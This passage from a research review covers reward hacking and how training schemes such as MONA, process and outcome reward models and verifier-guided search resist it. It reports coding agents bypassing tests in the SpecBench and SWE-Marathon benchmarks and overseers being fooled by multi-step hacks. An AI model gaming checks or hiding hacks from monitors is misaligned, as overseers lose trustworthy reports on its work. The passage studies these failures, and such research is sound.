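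They also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they gave each rewritten application to an untrained copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The horizon was still one step, but the decisions again came to depend on nationality. A one-step horizon removes the incentive to cooperate with one's own later self, but not the incentive to influence another decision-maker whose results determine the approval.

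AggreVaTe, an imitation method in which an expert finishes the run and the resulting cost becomes the label, could have the same problem if an agent learned to mislead the expert. Liang and colleagues' method, which collects feedback after simulated purchases, also depends on outcomes. It reduced the chatbot's false promises, which are a single-step hack, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such feedback can bring back multi-step hacks. For very capable future systems, they would prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to use other methods against single-step hacks.

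An overseer's predictions can also lead her to approve of a reward hack. Filan describes three possible overseers. The first doesn't foresee that an action will lead to a high reward later, so she doesn't approve of it for that reason. The second foresees the reward and sees that the agent would get it by cheating, so she disapproves. The third is dangerous because she foresees the reward but not the cheating. In the earlier camera example, she would predict the wonderful footage, miss the tampering and add the same 59 points to the first step as a full-horizon learner would.

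Lindner thinks overseers will seldom have this mix of knowledge and ignorance. He argues that someone who doesn't understand a hack will usually find the preparations for it strange and should rate them lower than an ordinary plan. He accepts that a prediction market might fail this way, because its traders would profit from predicting the reward correctly even if the agent got it by cheating.

Filan suggests a more ordinary case, in which an agent sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that the company or program will probably meet the target, but can't tell how. Lindner replies that if she approves because she expects success, she is in effect giving the outcome reward early. He regards this as the main problem in designing approval and has no general solution.

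### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The researchers calculated the approval exactly in Camera Dropbox, which nobody could do in real tasks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead used the difference between two probabilities, each estimated by a simple classifier. One was the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other that it belonged to the hack.

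| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its findings but don't replicate them in a new training run. Only the last row is a new result. In about 88 per cent of cases, the agent with learned approval neither hacked nor did what it should.

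Heath's training runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to hack it. Longer training might lead to good behaviour or to hacking, so the result shows little about whether learned approval is safe.

The classifiers also needed correctly labelled examples of hacks, but MONA is supposed to help when people can't recognise a hack. The exact approval has a similar weakness as evidence, because the researchers derived it from a policy that already did the task correctly. Neither version shows how well MONA works with an overseer who has to judge unfamiliar plans.

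### Single-step hacks, step size and lost strategies

MONA gives no protection against a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could also cheat while writing the code, regardless of the tests it had written earlier. Lindner says this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that the penalty for long code helped prevent it.

His case for MONA is that single-step hacks are easier to find and fix than multi-step ones. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also move gradually into situations that people don't understand, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement.

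How much protection a one-step horizon offers depends on what counts as a step. A step could be one reply in a conversation, one request to a website or a whole day's work. If it is a day's work, an agent could prepare a hack and carry it out within one step, and the horizon would offer no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. For a very capable agent, that might be very small. But a smaller step achieves less by itself, so more of its score has to come from the overseer's view of where it leads.

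MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, such as AlphaGo's move 37 if she didn't see its point. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the loss might be modest. He says people often understand a surprising opening move after playing through about ten further moves, while a whole game lasts around 200. He proposes training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement, and measuring how far the program surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but didn't think DeepMind should do it at that point.

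Lindner expects that MONA could produce agents well above human level, though perhaps not as good as the best agents outcome training could produce with a correct reward. He bases this on his experience as a researcher, where he often recognises an excellent proposal that he would never have thought of. The argument is reasonable for tasks where judging is easier than inventing, but experiments have not yet tested it.

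In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most reward hacks and correct the reward. They expect hacks to become harder to detect and correct. If a monitor's warnings lower the reward, ordinary training may teach a capable agent to avoid detection instead of teaching it to stop hacking. They compare this to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant ones alive.

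### Evidence from long programming tasks

The length of a task can differ from the horizon used in training. Developers can train a model on single replies and then let it work alone for ten hours, or train it on the final result of a long task and then ask it for one reply. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured cheating by existing models in long programming tasks. Neither involved training a model, so their results cannot show whether a shorter training horizon would have prevented the cheating.

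*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a tool for reading data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could use one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the instructions required. The paper measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

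Almost all agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

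Reward hacking probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed together, or the program missed unusual cases. An honest programmer who lacked the skill to finish the job could leave the same gap. Two results fit this explanation. Better models had smaller gaps, and when Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database program but grew by 25 points for a compiler.

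One compiler run gives clearer evidence of hacking. The agent worked inside a search procedure that generated many versions of the program and kept the one with the best score on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search replaced it with a version that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This selection took place when the model was being used, and it favoured the hack whatever horizon the developers had used in training.

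In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate attempts to cheat. They used 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and gave the agents two to ten hours. They tested 13 combinations of model and software five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30 per cent of the tasks.

The researchers used a language model to help examine the record of every run. Agents took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8 per cent of runs, and in 10.2 per cent they submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. The true number of attempts may be higher, since the audit could find only those that left traces.

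On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted an attempted bypass in 26 per cent of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent of its 200. Task length can't explain this difference. Differences in training might, but the benchmark includes no information about the models' training horizons.

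## Value models and step verifiers in searches for a correct answer

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner comparison of outcome training and decision training than long programming tasks do, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each step. Researchers have used mathematics problems to compare value models with step verifiers, and which works better depends largely on whether the planner chooses among finished solutions or decides which unfinished ones to continue.

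### A dead end and a slip

A value model estimates the chance that a solver will reach the correct answer if it continues from the steps written so far:

value = P(final answer is correct | question, steps 1 to t)

A step verifier estimates the chance that the latest step is correct:

step score = P(step t is correct | question, steps 1 to t)

The Game of 24 shows the difference. A player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and any of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With 4, 4, 10 and 10, one solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4. Suppose a language model proposes three first steps and tries to finish the puzzle eight times from each.

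| First step | Correct? | Successful attempts | Step score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 = 100 | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 + 10 = 20 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 = 10 | No | 5 of 8 | 0 | 0.63 |

The step 10 + 10 = 20 is correct, but it is a dead end because no combination of all three remaining numbers (4, 4 and 20) makes 24. In the last row, the model has dropped a zero, which it usually corrects in the next line. A step verifier ranks the dead end above this error, while a value model does the reverse. The step verifier also gives the first two rows the same score, so a planner that relies on it may keep the dead end and discard the start that leads to the solution.

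The slip's value depends on the solver, whereas the dead end is worth 0 for every solver. The slip would also be worth 0 for a model that never rereads its work, because that model would always fail after making it.

The value model's ranking is the useful one for someone who needs only the answer, but a solution without the slip would better serve a student who wants to learn the method.

### Choosing among finished solutions

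Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained two evaluators to help choose among the solutions. The first learned from outcomes, with every step of a solution labelled by whether the solution's final answer was right. The second, a step verifier, learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

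The two evaluators performed almost equally well. The outcome-trained evaluator chose a wrong answer in 14.8 per cent of cases, and 4.4 per cent of its solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step. For the step verifier, the figures were 14.1 and 3.5 per cent. Taking the most common answer, without an evaluator, gave 22.3 and 11.4 per cent.

The case for step feedback was stronger when the researchers trained the solver itself. A model that learned only from final answers gave wrong answers about as often as one that imitated people's worked solutions (23.5 against 22.3 per cent). But 19.8 per cent of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent for the imitating model.

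The evaluators were also more alike than their labels suggest. The step verifier started from the outcome-trained evaluator's weights. The outcome-trained evaluator's predictions agreed with the step labels more often (85 per cent) than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this agreement with the step labels may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can more often lead to a highly rated result.

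In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. They used a version of GPT-4, a harder set of competition problems called MATH, and about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their step verifier scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a single bad step lowered the score sharply. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give a score of about 0.09.

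Given a large pool of solutions to each of the 500 test problems, the step verifier picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of them. An outcome-trained evaluator did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the step verifier as the number of candidates grew. The two evaluators had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step verifier to supply the labels, and training on step labels again gave better results.

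Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling another attempt as failed gives an evaluator little new information. A step label also shows where the error is. They think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage because that study used far fewer step labels.

The labellers distinguished correct steps that made progress from correct steps that didn't, but the scoring method that worked best counted both as good, so the evaluator largely ignored progress. This can do a lot of harm when the planner still has to choose its next step. It matters little for finished solutions, because one that contains only correct steps and ends in an answer has usually reached the right answer.

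### Guiding an unfinished solution

In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) argue that a planner should judge unfinished solutions by whether they are likely to reach a correct answer. They prove that ordinary outcome training produces an evaluator that does this.

The proof uses the practice of copying a solution's final label to all its steps. Suppose ten training solutions begin with the same step, and seven of them end in the right answer. The evaluator sees that step seven times with the label 1 and three times with the label 0. If it gives the step a score of v, its total squared error is

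7(1 − v)² + 3v²

which is smallest at v = 0.7, the share of solutions that succeeded. The evaluator therefore learns values without anyone having to run extra continuations from each step. When it scores a finished solution, no future remains to predict, and the same number is an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

To compare the labels, the researchers trained three evaluators on the same Game of 24 solutions. One learned from outcomes, one from whether each step was correct, and one from whether each step was both correct and part of some solution. A program could determine this last label by listing all the solutions. The planner was allowed 20 candidates at each step and kept between one and ten of them. In the top row of the table, it instead finished 20 solutions without guidance and used the evaluator only to choose among them.

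| How the planner used the evaluator | Outcome labels | Correct steps | Correct and useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose among 20 finished solutions | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| Kept 10 candidates at each step | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| Kept 4 candidates at each step | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
| Kept 1 candidate at each step | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

The same step verifier solved 60.3 per cent of the puzzles when it chose among finished solutions, but only 6 per cent when it chose every step. That was worse than a single unguided attempt by the solver, which was correct 8.8 per cent of the time. In this game many correct steps are dead ends, and the labels for correctness and usefulness agreed only 56.9 per cent of the time.

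The right-hand column shows that step labels can guide a search well if they account for where the step leads. Here a program had all the solutions, but in most tasks an overseer would have to foresee where a step leads, as she does when giving approval in MONA.

On GSM8K, where the two kinds of step label agreed 98.6 per cent of the time, the choice between them made little difference. With 20 candidates, about 66 per cent of the finished solutions were correct whether outcome labels or correctness labels guided the search. But outcome labels required only 7,473 known answers, one for each training question, whereas correctness labels took 2.6 million judgements of individual steps from GPT-4.

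These findings are compatible with those of Lightman and colleagues, who used their evaluator only on finished solutions. Step labels helped it find mistakes in completed work, but they would not necessarily help a planner avoid dead ends. Uesato and colleagues had seen a hint of this in early tests, where choosing after every step instead of at the end raised the share of wrong answers by one to two percentage points. But the top row of the table doesn't show the advantage for step labels that Lightman and colleagues found. The differences in that row are small compared with the variation between runs, and Yu and colleagues note that solvers sometimes reached 24 despite a wrong step, producing solutions that an outcome-trained evaluator accepts and a step verifier rejects.

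### Step labels estimated from outcomes

Because human labels are expensive, many developers label each step by how often continuations from it succeed. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* describes a method called OmegaPRM, which finds the first bad step by repeatedly halving the part of the solution that could contain it. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four checks instead of 16.

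An evaluator trained on such labels is closer to a value model, even if its developers call it something else. For example, *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a "process reward model" whose training target is the success rate itself.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team measured what this does to an evaluator. They trained the same model on four sets of labels and tested each version on two tasks. The first was to choose the best of eight finished solutions. The second, ProcessBench, was to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that it had none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

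| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer, best of 8 | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Continuations, the public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Judgements by people | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The evaluator trained on the team's continuations was the best at choosing solutions, but the differences were small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2 per cent, higher than any of the four. The differences in finding errors were much larger, and the evaluator trained on human judgements was by far the best, even though its data set was the smallest.

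One reason is that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. A continuation that recovers from a mistake gives the mistaken step a good label, just as the slip in the Game of 24 example had a value of 0.63. On flawed solutions with correct answers, the evaluator trained on Math-Shepherd found the error only 3.8 per cent of the time on average, and the one trained on human labels found it 38.2 per cent. Best-of-eight selection can't reveal this weakness, because it counts only the final answer.

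The best way to combine the step scores also differed. Multiplying them worked better than using the last one for evaluators trained on human or model judgements, but the last score worked best for evaluators trained on continuations, as one would expect if they had learned values. Suppose a solver has an even chance of success after each of its first four steps and then finds the right answer. The values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their product is about 0.06 even though the solution is correct, whereas the last value is 1.

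Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge indicated the same error location. This removed about 60 per cent of the data, but an evaluator trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Agreement between an outcome-based method and a judge therefore seems a useful filter, though it can't catch mistakes that both miss.

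### Step scores as rewards for the solver

The evaluators discussed so far select from a solver's outputs. Developers can also use the evaluators' scores as rewards to train the solver, but they must then decide how to add up the scores.

If a solver receives 0.9 for every step that looks correct and training adds the scores together, a good three-step solution earns 2.7. Inserting five trivial but correct steps raises the total to 7.2. A solution with eight 0.9 steps and one serious error, scored at 0.1, earns 7.3. In the 2025 paper *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues report that models trained on summed scores learned to produce high-scoring steps without solving the problem. They propose using the lowest later score instead of the sum. The first two solutions would then be worth 0.9 each and the flawed one 0.1, so padding would not raise a solution's value and a single serious error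 would lower it.

Another possible remedy comes from *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which recommends that a step's reward be its advantage, meaning how much it changes the chance of success, instead of the chance itself. Suppose one unfinished solution has a 90 per cent chance of success before and after a step that restates the question, while a step in another raises its chance from 30 to 60 per cent. Ranking by value favours the first solution (0.9 against 0.6), but ranking by progress favours the second (0.3 against 0), which gives the planner a reason to explore starts it would otherwise discard. Trivial steps earn nothing if the estimates are exact.

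The paper measures the advantage under a second policy, called the prover, which continues the solution in place of the model being trained. A prover that solves every problem from any starting point gives good and bad steps the same advantage, as does one that always fails. In a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence, a suitable prover helped a weak model reach full accuracy within 350 rounds of training. The researchers used exact advantages in that task, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with learned ones.

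According to the performance difference lemma, without discounting, the sum of the advantages under the prover over a solver's run equals, on average, the solver's performance minus the prover's. The prover's performance is fixed, so the solver can raise this sum only by solving more problems. This result applies only if the solver is trained on the sum over the whole run. A solver trained on one step at a time would only learn to choose steps that improve the prover's chance of success.

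In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, also from 2025, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows, so the penalty for long tasks isn't exponential. The factor could still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 50-step task would need 2,500 times as much data. The result also assumes that the outcome is the total of the step rewards, so it doesn't cover cases where judges' ratings conflict with outcomes.

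DeepSeek's researchers decided against step verifiers when they trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and they thought that automatic labels weren't good enough and that human labels couldn't be produced at the necessary scale. A learned verifier also encouraged reward hacking, and retraining it complicated the training process. They still considered step verifiers useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Their attempt to improve the model through Monte Carlo tree search also failed, partly because they couldn't train a good enough value model.

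In a small experiment from July 2026, training on step rewards produced higher accuracy than training on final answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a language model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. It answered 63.73 per cent of test questions correctly after training on step rewards and 53.75 per cent after training on final answers. Three mixtures of the rewards gave 61.1, 57.4 and 49.3 per cent, and the lowest score came from the mixture that put nine tenths of the weight on the final answer.

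This comparison is inconclusive because the researchers ran each version only once. The step rewards also contained more information, since a program awarded them for matching the calculations in a reference solution. A model that received only the final answer had to find those calculations itself.

Contrary to the paper's abstract, the step-trained model's reasoning wasn't better either. The researchers examined the reasoning on 45 questions and rated 22 per cent of the step-trained model's solutions as valid, compared with 40 per cent of the outcome-trained model's. The step-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. This fits the concern about padding, even though the reward was the share of correct steps instead of their sum and penalised very long solutions.

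### Why guided search loses its lead

Value models and step verifiers both help a planner that writes only one solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that this advantage shrinks and then reverses as the planner writes more solutions.

The experiments used beam search with two 7-billion-parameter language models. At each step, the planner generated eight continuations of every solution it had kept. The experiments compared this with unguided sampling, in which the model writes the same number of solutions independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

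The table shows how many percentage points guided search was ahead of or behind unguided sampling for one of the two models. MATH problems have five difficulty levels. For the unfamiliar problems, the researchers left the level in question out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
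| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance helped at every difficulty level with one solution and hurt at every level with 32. The loss from using the value model rose steadily with difficulty, from 3.1 points at level 1 to 23.9 at level 5, and was considerably larger on unfamiliar problems. The step verifier's losses were larger in every row, but on familiar problems they were greatest at levels 3 and 4, and unfamiliarity added only one or two points. On MATH as a whole, unguided sampling overtook the value model at only four solutions.

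To find the cause, the researchers checked which unfinished solutions the planner could still have completed. They counted an unfinished solution as valid if at least one of several continuations (16 for MATH) reached the right answer. When value-guided search failed on MATH, the planner had usually generated at least one valid unfinished solution but later discarded all the valid ones. This happened in 80 per cent of failures with one language model and 77 per cent with the other. In the remaining failures, there was no valid unfinished solution to choose from at some step. The researchers didn't repeat this breakdown for the step verifier.

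A guided search can beat one unguided attempt but lose to many. Suppose each unguided attempt at a problem has a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is then about 97 per cent. Now suppose a guided search has ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of discarding every partial solution that could still lead to a correct answer. The search can succeed at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time. Keeping more partial solutions raises that limit only if it makes the evaluator less likely to discard all the valid ones.

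With the beam fixed at eight places, generating more candidates for each place didn't improve coverage and sometimes reduced it. The researchers also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising, but the share for which the evaluator kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Adding candidates also makes it more likely that a bad one will get a high score by mistake, a problem that affects finished solutions too.

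The planner kept a valid start more often when it relied less on the scores and selected candidates partly at random, with better odds for those that scored higher. In the most random setting, the improvement was 6 points on MATH and 11 on the unfamiliar problems. The researchers measured this separately at each selection, so it's unclear how much a complete search would gain.

Coverage favours unguided sampling because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 solutions is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. That is reasonable when a program can check every answer, as in formal theorem proving. If the planner has to give a single answer, a search that produces a larger share of correct solutions may be better even if it covers fewer problems. In 2023 experiments by Yu and colleagues on GSM8K, a planner using Llama-2 with 100 candidates gave the right answer 73.8 per cent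 of the time with value guidance and 71.9 per cent without it. With Mistral, a stronger model, it scored 84.7 per cent with or without guidance.

The comparison also gave the guided planner more computation than unguided sampling. Yu and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of finished solutions, but the guided planner generated eight candidates for each step it kept. It therefore did much more computation for its 32 solutions, yet it still covered fewer problems.

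The step verifier's results are also weak evidence about human judgement of steps, because its training labels came from Math-Shepherd and were themselves estimated from continuations. The labels were noisy and some were missing, which the researchers think may explain why the verifier did worse than the value model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on the same data was the worst at finding errors. A verifier trained on careful human labels might discard fewer valid starts, although the Game of 24 results suggest that it would still have trouble with correct steps that don't lead to a solution.

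## Choosing the best of many candidates with an imperfect evaluator

In searches for mathematical answers, planners sometimes did worse when they had more candidates to choose from. The reason is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the evaluator makes only one choice. If the evaluator's errors are random and of ordinary size, extra candidates improve the choice, although the chosen candidate is worth less than its score suggests. Extra candidates make the choice worse when some errors are very large, or when the errors favour bad candidates.

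### How strongly a search selects

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by how far the selected behaviour diverges from a baseline. In best-of-n sampling, the baseline is a single random candidate. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Q(x) is the baseline's probability of producing candidate x, P(x) is the probability that the planner ends up choosing x, and the sum runs over all possible candidates. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

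For best-of-n, the formula becomes

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

provided that candidates never tie. To derive it, rank all possible candidates from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank below it. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 16 candidates gives 1.84 nats and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.91.

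Repeated selection increases pressure much faster. Choosing the best of four continuations adds 0.64 nats, so doing it at each of ten steps adds 6.36 nats. Matching that with a single selection would require choosing the best of about 1,600 complete candidates, whereas repeated selection requires the evaluator to score only 40 continuations.

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the evaluator. Picking the candidate with the highest random number produces the same divergence as picking the one a perfect judge prefers. KL therefore measures how much selection has changed behaviour, but not whether the change is an improvement.

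### The optimiser's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse. On average, the option with the highest estimated value turns out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

Suppose each candidate's true value and the evaluator's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen candidate has a true value of about 1.8 on average.

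| Candidates | KL (nats) | Score of the chosen candidate | Its true value | True value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The overestimate grows from 1.8 with 100 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000, but the true value of the chosen candidate rises too. With this evaluator, selecting from more candidates therefore doesn't by itself make the planner's choices worse.

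A designer who knows how noisy the evaluator is can correct the estimate. The expected value of a candidate is its score multiplied by

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

which is one half in this example. Halving every score removes the overconfidence without changing which candidate wins. The correction changes the choice only if the evaluator is noisier for some candidates than for others. For example, a familiar plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. A strange plan with a score of 4 and an error variance of 4 has an expected value of only 0.8, so the planner should choose the familiar one.

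### Four ways a proxy can fail

The optimiser's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Choosing basketball players by height, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), can illustrate all of them:

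- *Regressional:* the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A team of very tall players will be better than average, but less good than their height suggests, because skill also depends on other things.
- *Extremal:* the relationship changes at the extremes. Height helps most players, but some of the tallest people in the world have a medical condition that makes running difficult.
- *Causal:* changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Thicker soles make the players taller without improving their game.
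- *Adversarial:* someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. Once weak players learn that the team selects by height, they stand on tiptoe to be measured.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional mechanism the easiest to deal with, because a statistical correction like the one above is enough. The extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate, because typical candidates show no sign of it and the change can be abrupt.

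Best-of-n sampling is mainly exposed to the regressional and extremal mechanisms when the program that writes the candidates has no information about the evaluator. The other two become more important when training makes that program more likely to write candidates that score highly. To influence the evaluator, someone can also plant text in a document that the planner reads.

### Rare errors that are very large

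A small change to the numerical example produces an extremal failure. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score, whatever it is worth. In a second version, these candidates still score about 10 on average but are worth 3 points less than ordinary ones.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | True value without the bug | True value with the bug | True value if the bug favours bad candidates |
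|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.7 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

The bug barely affects a planner that chooses among 16 candidates. When a planner chooses among 1,000, at least one candidate usually triggers the bug, and the planner's choice then depends mostly on which ones happen to do so. In the last column, this planner does worse than choosing at random. The first version of the bug raises the evaluator's mean squared error on random candidates only from 1 to 1.1, so a test on typical candidates could easily miss it.

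In the version where the bug is unrelated to value, the true value rises slightly again between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. By then about ten candidates trigger the bug, all with the same 10-point bonus, and the planner picks the best-looking of them. This recovery wouldn't happen if there were always a rarer and larger error to find.

An evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a planner accepts only candidates that score above a rising threshold. It assumes that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value has a much lighter one, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to that of candidates chosen at random, even though their scores can rise without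 limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit instead.

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its value and the evaluator's error, and it scores 10. If value and error are both standard normal, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10, because one very extreme draw is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. If instead the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ for large errors, while value stays normal, a value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. A very high score is therefore good evidence of quality when errors are normal, but almost no evidence when they are heavy-tailed.

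*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a score that is also the sum of the goal and an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak version of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. When the goal itself has a thick tail, as returns on investments in new companies do, a very high estimate may reflect a real opportunity.

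When errors are heavy-tailed, KL divergence can also understate optimization pressure. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A system could produce errors above a million in one case out of 100,000 and otherwise behave as before. This would add at least 10 to its average score but only about 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policy reaches any given average score with arbitrarily small divergence.

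Their tests of actual evaluators were more reassuring. They used two reward models, which are evaluators fitted to human preferences or to ratings by other models, to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments each. The larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to look for texts with extreme scores. Even if a chatbot gave the best of these 1 per cent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, and this would require a shift of more than 13 nats.

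This is evidence that the errors of these two models have light tails, though the researchers couldn't search all possible texts. It doesn't show that strong selection is safe, because light tails guarantee good results only if error and value are independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is exactly right about candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1, and makes normal, unbiased errors about the rest. At very high thresholds, nearly all accepted candidates are mediocre ones with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average value of accepted candidates tends to 0. The limit should be 1, since the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest error to pass, but in either case the average value doesn't keep rising with the score.

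### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (released in 2022, published in 2023). Repeatedly measuring true quality with human raters would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on data labelled by the gold model. They then selected outputs or trained language models for a high proxy score and measured the gold score of the results.

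If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the baseline's gold score is set to 0, they found that the gold score follows

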